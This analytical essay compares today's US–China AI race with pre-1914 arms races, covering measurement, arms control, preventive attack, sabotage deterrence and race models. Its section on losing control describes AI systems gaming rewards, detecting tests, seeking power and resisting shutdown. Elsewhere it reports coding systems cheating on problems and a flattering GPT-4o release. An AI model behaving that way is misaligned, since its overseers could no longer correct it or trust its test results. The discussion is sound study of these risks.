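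Two contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because it leads companies and governments to take risks. Kreps's argument requires measurement to keep up with the technology, but METR's difficulty with the newest models suggests that measurement is already falling behind.

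### Can the other side catch up in time?

Short build times are less dangerous if rivals can respond equally quickly. Epoch estimates that the best open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best models overall. According to Ferguson, Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to eighteen months. Such quick imitation should be reassuring under Huntington's theory of races in technology.

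But a delay of a few months matters more when the technology moves quickly. If time horizons double every four months, a country that is four months behind has models with half the leader's horizon. A country that is a year behind has one-eighth, and one that is two years behind has one sixty-fourth. Time horizons don't measure military strength, but such fast growth explains why a company might care about a lead that would have seemed trivial in shipbuilding. In May 2026 Anthropic urged the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China.

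The gap for open models also shows only how fast the models spread. A country could be close behind in the quality of its models but far behind in how much it can do with them, because running them for millions of users or thousands of military tasks takes large numbers of chips. Anthropic claims that stricter export controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, but it has a commercial interest in that policy, so its estimate needs independent support.

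### Will money, chips or power slow it down?

The European great powers' military spending rose 50 percent between 1908 and 1913, or about 8 percent a year. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to raise their capital spending by 77 percent in one year, from $410 billion in 2025 to about $725 billion in 2026, according to a *Financial Times* count reported by Tom's Hardware. Fitzgerald's October range would put the rise at 76 to 80 percent. At 77 percent a year, spending would grow by half in less than nine months, whereas the European powers took five years.

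The two figures are not like for like, for several reasons:

- The European powers were arming against one another. The four companies are all American and compete mainly for customers.
- The European figure covers whole military budgets, including soldiers' pay and food. The company figure covers only capital investment, which usually varies more from year to year, and some of it pays for ordinary cloud computing or for Amazon's warehouses.
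- The European figure is a five-year average and hides sudden increases, such as the rise of half in German army spending in 1913. The company figure is for a single year in the middle of a boom.

The comparison therefore shows how fast the industry is expanding its capacity, and leaves open how fast any state is arming.

Spending at this rate is already straining the companies. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the combined free cash flow (the money left after running costs and investment) of Google, Meta and Amazon fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later. Love and Soper (2026), in *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth*, describe unprecedented borrowing and a record one-day fall in Alphabet's shares that wiped out nearly $500 billion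 in market value.

Ferguson cites estimates that the industry could invest up to $9 trillion over five years. A 10 percent return would be $900 billion a year in profit, which he says would require about $2.7 trillion in annual revenue.

These are signs of what Richardson called fatigue, but they had not stopped the growth by the end of October. Amazon and Google left their plans unchanged, and Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald attributes this to other firms delivering capacity late, not to a shortage of money. SpaceX, which is also building data centres, plans to invest $278 billion in 2027, more than three times its figure for 2026.

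Physical limits may therefore constrain AI competition before financial ones do. Those Ferguson lists include chip factories, the machines that make advanced chips, electricity, and the engineers and electricians needed to build data centres. Public opposition is another limit. He cites Data Center Watch's count of at least 48 American projects, worth $156 billion, that local opponents blocked or delayed in 2025.

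These limits affect the two countries differently. China cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, but it generates more electricity than the United States and builds data centres faster. If a chip shortage holds China back while the United States keeps growing, it could increase China's fear of falling behind, as budget limits increased Germany's in 1914.

### Why AI is hard to bring under arms control

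Governments could set their own limit by treaty, as the naval powers did in 1922. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines 24 military technologies to see why such agreements suit some weapons better than others. Almost all have civilian uses too, so civilian use alone could not explain the difference.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe instead asked whether an observer can tell a technology's military version from its civilian one, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. If observers can't tell the versions apart, parties to an agreement need close inspections to detect cheating. If the technology is widely used, inspectors who check one weapon may learn secrets about many others.

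| | Few uses | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: the superpowers agreed limits without on-site inspections | Warships: the treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel plants: states accepted inspections because these revealed little about other forces | Satellites and cyber weapons: almost no agreements, and none with sound verification |

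Battleships had heavy guns and armour that merchant ships lacked, so each navy could check on the others from a distance. Anti-satellite weapons were very hard to tell apart from harmless spacecraft, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In 1978–79, the Soviet Union wanted the planned American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The United States refused, but could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Two further rounds of talks in the 1980s also failed, partly because the United States would not let inspectors near its other space systems.

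In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the same "dead zone" as satellites. Software that plans deliveries can also plan military supply, and a drone that surveys crops may need little change to survey a battlefield. An inspector might have to examine a model's code, training data and how its owner uses it, which would expose commercial and military secrets. They therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants.

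They suggest that governments could choose to make the distinction clearer. In the early 1960s, the superpowers launched missiles and space rockets from similar pads. By the 1970s they kept their missiles in hardened underground silos, which made them easy to tell apart from space rockets and removed one obstacle to limits. Leading states and companies could similarly form a "cartel" that required military AI to run on separate hardware or carry technical markers.

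This plan's weakness is that a marker identifies only those who agree to use it. A missile silo is hard to disguise, but a government that wanted to cheat could run an unmarked model in a commercial data centre. Distinguishability can also arise by accident, as it did with silos, which the superpowers built to protect their missiles rather than to help inspectors.

Vaynman and Volpe's argument is also a serious problem for Ferguson's proposal. He does not explain how the United States and China would check each other's models, and a ban on spreading them would have to take effect within months, before open models caught up. A treaty limiting large data centres would be easier to check because they are visible. But it would restrict civilian AI along with military AI, which Vaynman and Volpe expect states to refuse.

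### What if AI speeds up AI research?

Three of the problems already exist, and none of them depends on AI improving itself. New models appear within months, rivals cannot measure them reliably, and inspectors cannot easily separate military from civilian uses.

Two other conditions still hold reasonably well, because average progress has been regular and followers have caught up quickly. Both could fail if AI greatly accelerated AI research, since a better model would help its makers build the next one sooner. If a laboratory is four months ahead of its rival and its research becomes twice as fast, then in the four months the rival needs to reach the leader's old position, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in eight. The gap doubles, and it keeps growing unless the rival also speeds up.

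In September 2026 both leading American laboratories reported progress in automating AI research. Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February. OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry".

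These reports come from companies describing their own products, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's system completed successfully. OpenAI also said that people still set its research priorities. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that newer models had made little progress on OpenAI's tests of real research work.

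An independent study published in July by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a similar limit. AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on them rejected both results.

Automating even a large share of research may speed it up only modestly. If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would take 74 percent of the original time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. If the share rose to 90 percent, research would be ten times as fast, so a small effect now is weak evidence that the effect will stay small. The calculation leaves out any help Claude gives with the remaining work. It also leaves out the wait for computing power to run experiments, which faster researchers would not shorten.

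Epoch's index is a rough outside check. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the best score rose about 16 points a year, close to the earlier trend. A powerful feedback loop should eventually push scores well above that trend. By September it had not, although research done that summer might not yet have shown up in released models.

Faster research could also undermine weapons that now help keep the peace. Jervis's safest case was the missile submarine that an enemy cannot find. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast. By 2040 the science would have advanced by a century at the old rate, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines first deployed. They present this as an illustration rather than a forecast. A navy would still have to build the sensors and test them at sea, and AI might speed up those stages much less than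 the research.

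## Could rapid AI progress prompt a preventive attack?

Rapid AI progress could give the United States or China a motive for a preventive attack, but a deliberate war for that reason is unlikely. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and neither could be confident of stopping the other's AI programme by force. Covert sabotage is more plausible because it is cheaper and easier to deny. The danger would grow if leaders became convinced that a rival was about to gain a large and lasting advantage, even if they were wrong.

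### The case for expecting an attack

The argument concerns AGI, meaning AI able to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. It has five premises:

1. AGI would greatly shift the balance of power.
2. The shift would be fast.
3. The leader's advantage would last.
4. Rivals would see it coming.
5. An attack could stop it at a bearable cost.

If the five premises were independent and each had a 70 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about 17 percent. But they are not independent, because AI that rapidly improved its successors could make the shift large, fast and lasting at once. It might also leave rivals too little time to notice and respond, which would make an attack less likely.

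*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) offers a framework for judging such arguments. The newsletter Import AI quotes its four variables: the characteristics of the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of preventive action, the cost of that action, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Moltke's case for war in 1914 depended on the belief that conflict was inevitable, which is not among the five premises.

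They find that a preventive attack is more likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and more likely still if leaders also expect the change to be rapid and the first state to keep its lead. They predict that a state will attack only if force looks like a cost-effective way to prevent its decline.

Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI would know what the technology could do and might use it to make an attack more effective, while a state without it would have to risk war based on a forecast of what AGI could do.

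### Would AGI cancel nuclear deterrence?

Some writers think AGI could give one country a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way on everything indefinitely. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that a country is unlikely to gain such an advantage over a state with nuclear weapons, because that state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. By the same reasoning, even enormous economic growth from AGI would not let a country safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

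To escape retaliation, a state would need to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation in advance.

Suppose an attacker had to destroy 100 weapons and had a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. It would destroy all 100 only about 37 percent of the time. Even with a 99.9 percent chance for each weapon, at least one would survive about one time in ten.

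Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even harder to build. The other side could use decoys, or missiles that change course unpredictably. Even if a shield stopped every missile, the other side could smuggle in small nuclear bombs, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot intercept. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI might make submarines easier to find at sea. Fearon repeats a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could then keep their submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

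These countermeasures take time, however. If AI revealed a country's submarines within months and new hiding places took years to prepare, its government would have reason to worry in the meantime. But Fearon points out that the attacker would also face delays in building sensors and weapons. He accepts that states might enter costly and dangerous arms races to restore their ability to retaliate.

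In Fearon's older theory of war, a declining state may attack just because it fears having to accept worse bargains later. AGI could worsen those bargains even if nuclear deterrence holds. Fearon himself says that AGI might help a country take territory its rival does not consider vital, and that better targeting could help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. Nuclear weapons therefore do not entirely remove the motive for a preventive attack, but a government would have to care a great deal about such interests to risk nuclear retaliation against its own cities.

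### What if leaders believe otherwise?

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do. If Chinese leaders thought an American AGI would soon make their missiles useless, they might consider attacking even if they were wrong. Fearon's argument is compatible with Mueller's, but it helps keep the peace only if leaders accept it.

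Mistaken beliefs can also make leaders more cautious. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, as science fiction. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

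Private ownership of AI companies may not reassure rival states. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. These military researchers regarded DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

Uncertainty could also lead to war when neither side has a preventive motive. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments may disagree about who is stronger and both expect to win. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its computer systems.

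Fearon reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the same kind of cyberattack. Generals who suspect that an enemy has penetrated their systems may lose confidence in any complicated operation and become less willing to start one. The effect of such an attack therefore depends on whether leaders doubt their own forces or only underestimate their rival's.

Sarah Kreps thinks a long wait for AGI is more dangerous than a fast race. She assumes AGI could be another 15 to 30 years away and compares such a period of uncertainty to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks AGI, once it arrives, could help governments predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade. Her argument requires enough openness for governments to follow each other's progress through published tests and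 the scale of their computing power. She concedes that an open state may lose ground to a secretive one.

Her case for openness is stronger than her case for speed. Openness helps rivals judge each other's strength. Speed shortens the period of uncertainty, but it also leaves less time to compensate a declining state for its losses, and in the bargaining model that makes war more likely.

### Could an attack stop a rival's AI?

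Mueller's list of possible targets includes data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the AI models themselves, and the people who build or finance them. An attacker could use missiles, cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination or threats. Protecting so many targets would be difficult, but so would destroying enough of them. Mueller thinks the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it hard to attack effectively. Crippling it with missiles would take a large assault, which could provoke nuclear retaliation.

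Much of the knowledge would also survive a bombing. Engineers could rebuild from copies of their models if they had access to enough chips. An attack might therefore delay a rival by only a year or two, which weakens the case for it.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the security measures around a project to build superintelligence would probably concentrate it, making it more vulnerable to a single attack. They also see a dilemma for the leading country. If it is far ahead, its rival has a reason to attack. If the race is close, the rival may prefer to keep competing, but then the leader cannot slow down for safety without risking its lead.

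Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think either country might risk nuclear war to prevent a decisive shift in power, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They think this would be especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

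The Cuban case also shows how leaders can take that risk without attacking. The United States imposed a naval blockade instead of bombing the Soviet missiles, and the crisis ended in a bargain. American aircraft had photographed the missiles, and the navy could watch ships carry them away. A government that demanded an end to an AI project would find it harder to define its demand and check that the rival had complied.

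### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, explain it as a counterpart to mutually assured destruction. Under MAIM, no state would make an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, because it would know that its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded.

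IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from a think tank on AI policy, breaks the argument into three claims:

- China expects to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
- China therefore sabotages the American project, or threatens to.
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

All three claims are open to doubt. If Fearon is right, China's nuclear weapons would protect its most important interests even against a superintelligent rival. China could try to copy American advances instead of sabotaging them. The United States might retaliate or hide its work better instead of backing down.

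Even if the incentives were right, the threat would need a clear red line. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI advances through a series of new models, and governments may disagree about which one amounts to a bid for dominance. A rival would know how far it could safely go if the line were precise, but could provoke an attack unintentionally if it were vague.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would set rules for military strikes in advance. It would allow limited strikes against states that break the treaty, but only as a last resort after diplomacy has failed, and only until the threat is gone. Miles Brundage similarly distinguishes between enforcing agreed safety standards and launching a strike when no standards exist. Agreed rules would make it clearer what could lead to a strike,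 but governments would still need a way to detect violations.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that AGI development takes place inside commercial clouds, where it is far harder to monitor and respond to than a nuclear weapons programme. A government considering a preventive attack might therefore miss a dangerous project or sabotage a harmless one. Such mistakes could be common, since a state may attack on fairly weak suspicion.

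A small act of sabotage could also escalate into a large war through a series of reprisals, and the victim might blame the wrong country. Threatening to respond in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race, because it might gladly sacrifice its own weaker AI programme to wreck a better one. Mueller, citing his work with Rehman and colleagues, compares this to trading a rook for a queen in chess. The victim would have to threaten something worse, which makes escalation more likely.

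Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to show how sabotage could become normal. His simplest model is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. Some made-up payoffs illustrate the logic:

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
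|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3 each | US 1, China 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | US 4, China 1 | 2 each |

In Root's model, if China cooperates, the United States gets a payoff of 4 from sabotage and 3 from cooperation. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 from sabotage and 1 from cooperation. China faces the same choice, so both countries choose sabotage and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage to prevent a bid for dominance, but in this model both countries carry out the threat.

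Root finds that adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Adding shared dangers, such as losing control of AI, could make cooperation possible. The results depend on the model's assumed payoffs, so they show that mutual sabotage is possible in principle but not how likely it is.

An essay in AI Frontiers defends MAIM by arguing that superintelligence would create a motive for conflict whether or not anyone adopted the proposal. Rejecting MAIM would indeed not remove that motive. MAIM's defenders also think that suitable safeguards could turn an impulse towards sabotage into a system of deterrence. But those safeguards would have to solve the problems of red lines, visibility and escalation, and without them an explicit threat could make a rival more afraid.

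### Denial, punishment and reassurance

Mueller sorts the ways to prevent an attack into three groups. Denial makes an attack less likely to succeed, for example by hardening data centres, concealing them or keeping spare capacity elsewhere. Companies have to pay in advance for these measures, which may also slow their work. Punishment relies on retaliation, which may cost less to prepare but requires the victim to identify the attacker. Reassurance makes peace more attractive than attacking. It matters because desperation can lead a state to start a disastrous war, and Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as an example.

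These approaches can conflict. A country could reassure its rival by leaving its own data centres vulnerable, but that would make an attack easier. Destroying the rival's weapons in advance would confirm the rival's fears. Mueller therefore favours spare capacity and better ways to identify attackers, which protect a country without threatening anyone. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) builds on this idea with a broader plan to help the United States avoid disaster however AI develops, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

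Mueller also advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential. Companies have the opposite incentive, because bold claims attract investment. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, sees a dilemma for government advisers, because policymakers need to understand how powerful AI might become, but those who expect it to be most powerful may also have the strongest reason to attack.

Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could reassure its rivals by promising not to use AI to threaten their survival. Such a promise faces a commitment problem, because a penalty for breaking it that looks large today might seem trivial to a country that later dominated the world, and a new president might abandon it. They suggest measures such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that guide AI models, or designing hardware to prevent certain capabilities.

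None of these would fully reassure a government certain that the United States would gain overwhelming power and abuse it. But real governments are uncertain about both, so a modest increase in trust might be enough to make war look worse than waiting, especially to a rival that expected to catch up within a few years.

### How close is the parallel with 1914?

| Feature | Europe in 1914 | The United States and China in 2026 |
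|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | German generals expected France and Russia to gain a clear advantage by 1916–17 | Both sides may fear a shift, but nobody can date it |
| Belief that war is inevitable | Moltke and some others held it | Rivalry is intense, but the governments have agreed to talks on AI |
| Likely trigger | A crisis in the Balkans | A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips |
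| What an attack might achieve | A quick defeat of France, if the plan worked | Probably a delay in the rival's AI programme |
| Options short of war | Few ways to stop a rival army from growing | Cyberattacks, sabotage and limits on chip sales |
| Cost of a major war | Enormous, but a winner could hope to spare its own cities | Possible destruction of both countries' cities |

Nuclear weapons are the most important difference between 1914 and today. If Lieber is right that German leaders expected a long and bloody war, the prospect of heavy losses was not enough to deter them, but they could still hope to win. A nuclear war could destroy the winner's cities as well, and both governments know this beforehand.

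The remaining danger comes mainly from crises. Fearon compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome may prevail. A confrontation over Taiwan could become such a contest even if neither government wanted a war over AI. Rendall and colleagues also worry that a race would speed up the automation of weapons and leave leaders less time to decide. Leaders failed to avoid war in July 1914 even though they had days to consider their choices.

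Germany in 1914 was a strong state that expected its advantage to disappear. China trails the United States in the most advanced AI, so a Chinese attack to stop an American AGI would be closer to Japan's gamble in 1941 than to Germany's decision in 1914. The country most like Germany would be one that already had AGI and saw its rival about to catch up. Burdette and Demelash also think an attack is relatively more likely in that situation.

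## Can an AI race do harm without a war?

An AI race can do serious harm without a war, because an unsafe system may cause damage during development or use. The debate about 1914 cannot show how likely this is, because historians and statisticians judged arms races mainly by whether war followed. That made sense for the weapons they studied. A battleship in harbour cost money and alarmed neighbouring countries, but it endangered few people until war began.

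Some later weapons programmes endangered even the countries that ran them. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the example of a Soviet biological weapons laboratory that caused an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk. During the American project to build the atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The team calculated that this was improbable, and the United States went ahead with its first test. Such checks take time, and a rival's progress affects how much time a government or company is willing to spend on them.

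### A model in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

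Each team values the possible outcomes as follows:

- 1 if its own AI works
- 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the "enmity" between the teams, from 0 to 1
- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it

At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners on safety, because complete safety never lowers a team's score by more than one point.

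Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2. The risk of disaster depends on what they know.

**Neither team knows any capabilities, even its own.** If a team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/2, or 0.005. A win is worth at most 1, so the expected gain is at most 0.005. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now 0.01 more likely, an expected loss of 0.005. Cutting safety therefore never leaves a team better off, so both teams choose complete safety and the risk is zero.

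**When each team knows only its own capability**, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. A strong team expects to win, so it can be careful. A weak team takes large risks, but it wins only if its rival is even weaker. The average risk of disaster is one in three.

**Both teams know both capabilities.** The leader has to assume that its rival might drop all precautions to overtake it. If it leads by 0.3, it can raise its safety level only to 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. It can be completely safe only if it leads by at least 1. The average risk is 5/12, or about 42 percent.

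The formulas give these risks for other values:

| Enmity | Maximum capability (µ) | No capabilities known | Own capability known | Both capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In this table, neither lower enmity nor a greater role for skill ever increases the risk. Knowing the rival's capability as well as one's own raises the risk in two rows and lowers it in one. Adding teams usually raises the risk. At an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, going from two teams to five raises it from zero to 60 percent when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

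These percentages come from invented payoffs, so they don't measure how dangerous AI is. The model is useful because it shows that a close race can lead teams to take risks that none of them would take alone.

### Does openness make a race safer?

Older theories of arms races mostly favour openness. In Fearon's model of arming, secrecy forces states to build more weapons before they feel safe, and Debs and Monteiro show that secrecy can lead a state to attack on suspicion alone. Both theories are about the danger from a rival's weapons, whereas Armstrong and colleagues study the danger from a team's own haste, which grows when the team learns that its rival is close.

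Emery-Xu and colleagues show that either effect can be stronger. Armstrong's model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, but real research also depends on luck. They therefore add a "decisiveness" parameter, m, which measures how much a small lead matters:

Chance that state 1 wins = exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)]

Here k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores. A lead of 0.1 gives the leader a 52 percent chance of winning if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 10, and over 99 percent if m is 50. When m is low, cutting corners adds very little to a state's chance of winning, so the state has less reason to do it.

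Openness leads states to compete less if they discover a wide gap between them, but to cut back on safety if they discover they are close. In the paper's main example, which assumes high enmity, it is safer for both states to know each other's capabilities when m is below about 6. Above that, it is safer for each to know only its own.

The early work on the atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939–40, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. Secrecy and spending grew, and the United States later carried out its first test despite Teller's worries. The United States had also entered the war, so decisiveness is not the only explanation.

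Emery-Xu and colleagues also compare two Cold War races. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, hoping the United States would give up. American officials believed they were behind, so they built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The satellite *Sputnik*, by contrast, was a public demonstration of real Soviet progress. It showed the Americans that they were close behind, and they launched their own satellite four months later.

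These examples show that both hidden and visible capabilities can speed up a race. They are weaker evidence about safety, because a larger missile force or a faster satellite programme does not show that anyone neglected precautions.

The model also leaves out agreements to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that watch each other and can stop permanently. If each has only very unreliable information about the other, a firm that stops cannot count on its rival noticing in time to follow, so both may race until there is a disaster. If the information is accurate enough, both eventually stop, though each would prefer to stop second. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds a delay between building an AI system and releasing it, and finds that hidden capabilities make mutual restraint harder to sustain.

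What rivals can see of each other therefore matters. A company may hurry if it knows a rival is close, but it may be able to pause if it knows the rival has paused. Tracking computing power and energy use, as Sarah Kreps proposes, could help companies tell when a rival has paused, because it would reveal some of the rival's activity without showing exactly how good its models are.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) imagines that every laboratory publishes its discoveries immediately. No laboratory could then get ahead, so they would all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan concedes that real publication is slower and less complete, and that it also helps foreign rivals.

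### Do competitors really cut corners?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this with 338 people who played a race in pairs. In each round, a player could develop AI safely and advance one step, or develop it unsafely, advance one and a half steps and earn a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

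The experiment did not support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60 percent, and players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the opponent had just made one. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices, but the evidence was weaker. The players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment cannot show how company executives would treat a danger to everyone.

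In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that AI companies were already cutting corners by 2025. Outside testers often had a few days or weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and people reported that widely used coding systems cheated on programming problems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did.

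Shorter testing does not necessarily mean less safety, and Brundage accepts that companies had also become more efficient at testing. But he argues that efficiency cannot be the whole explanation, because companies would then have fixed more of the known or easily discovered problems before release. His evidence makes competitive pressure a plausible cause, but he does not measure how much of the change it caused.

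Corner-cutting could also help people outside the race. Brundage expects AI to make biological and cyber attacks easier for terrorists and criminals. Fearon, who doubts that AGI would overturn nuclear deterrence, considers the spread of such weapons a greater threat than war between great powers. Rivals that rush out models or protect them poorly could therefore do harm even if their governments remain on good terms.

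### Losing control of the technology

Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race carries the familiar dangers of defeat and war, and also a new danger that people could lose control of AI altogether. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour that seems to match what they want, but a capable system may find unintended ways to earn the reward. Developers also learn little from training about why a system behaves well, so it may act differently once people use it. The best models can often detect when they are being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring.

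An AI system could harm people without hating them. More power and resources would help it achieve almost any goal, and so would preventing anyone from switching it off. If its goal differed from what its developers intended, it might harm people as a side effect.

Racing makes this more likely because it leaves less time, money and staff for safety research. It also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to work together on the problem. Careful developers may not be able to prevent a disaster if a single careless one builds advanced AI first.

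The likelihood of such a disaster remains very uncertain. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Fearon questions whether anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that is, by assumption, beyond human imagination. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be real, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is a fair reply, but it does not establish how large the risk is.

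Some people think the danger is a reason to race. In 2024 the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a large lead would give the United States time to make AI safe. In Armstrong's model, the leader does choose complete safety if it is far enough ahead. But Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would use a lead this way, or that China would let it build one unopposed. They also see little sign that China is racing towards superintelligence, and worry that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

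The shared danger does give rivals a reason to help each other that Britain and Germany lacked in their naval race. Britain had nothing to gain from better German battleships, but the United States would benefit if China kept its AI under control. The United States helped a rival in this way during the Cold War, when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization.

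### Restraint and its limits in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy is consistent with Armstrong's model, in which a leader is only as careful as its lead allows.

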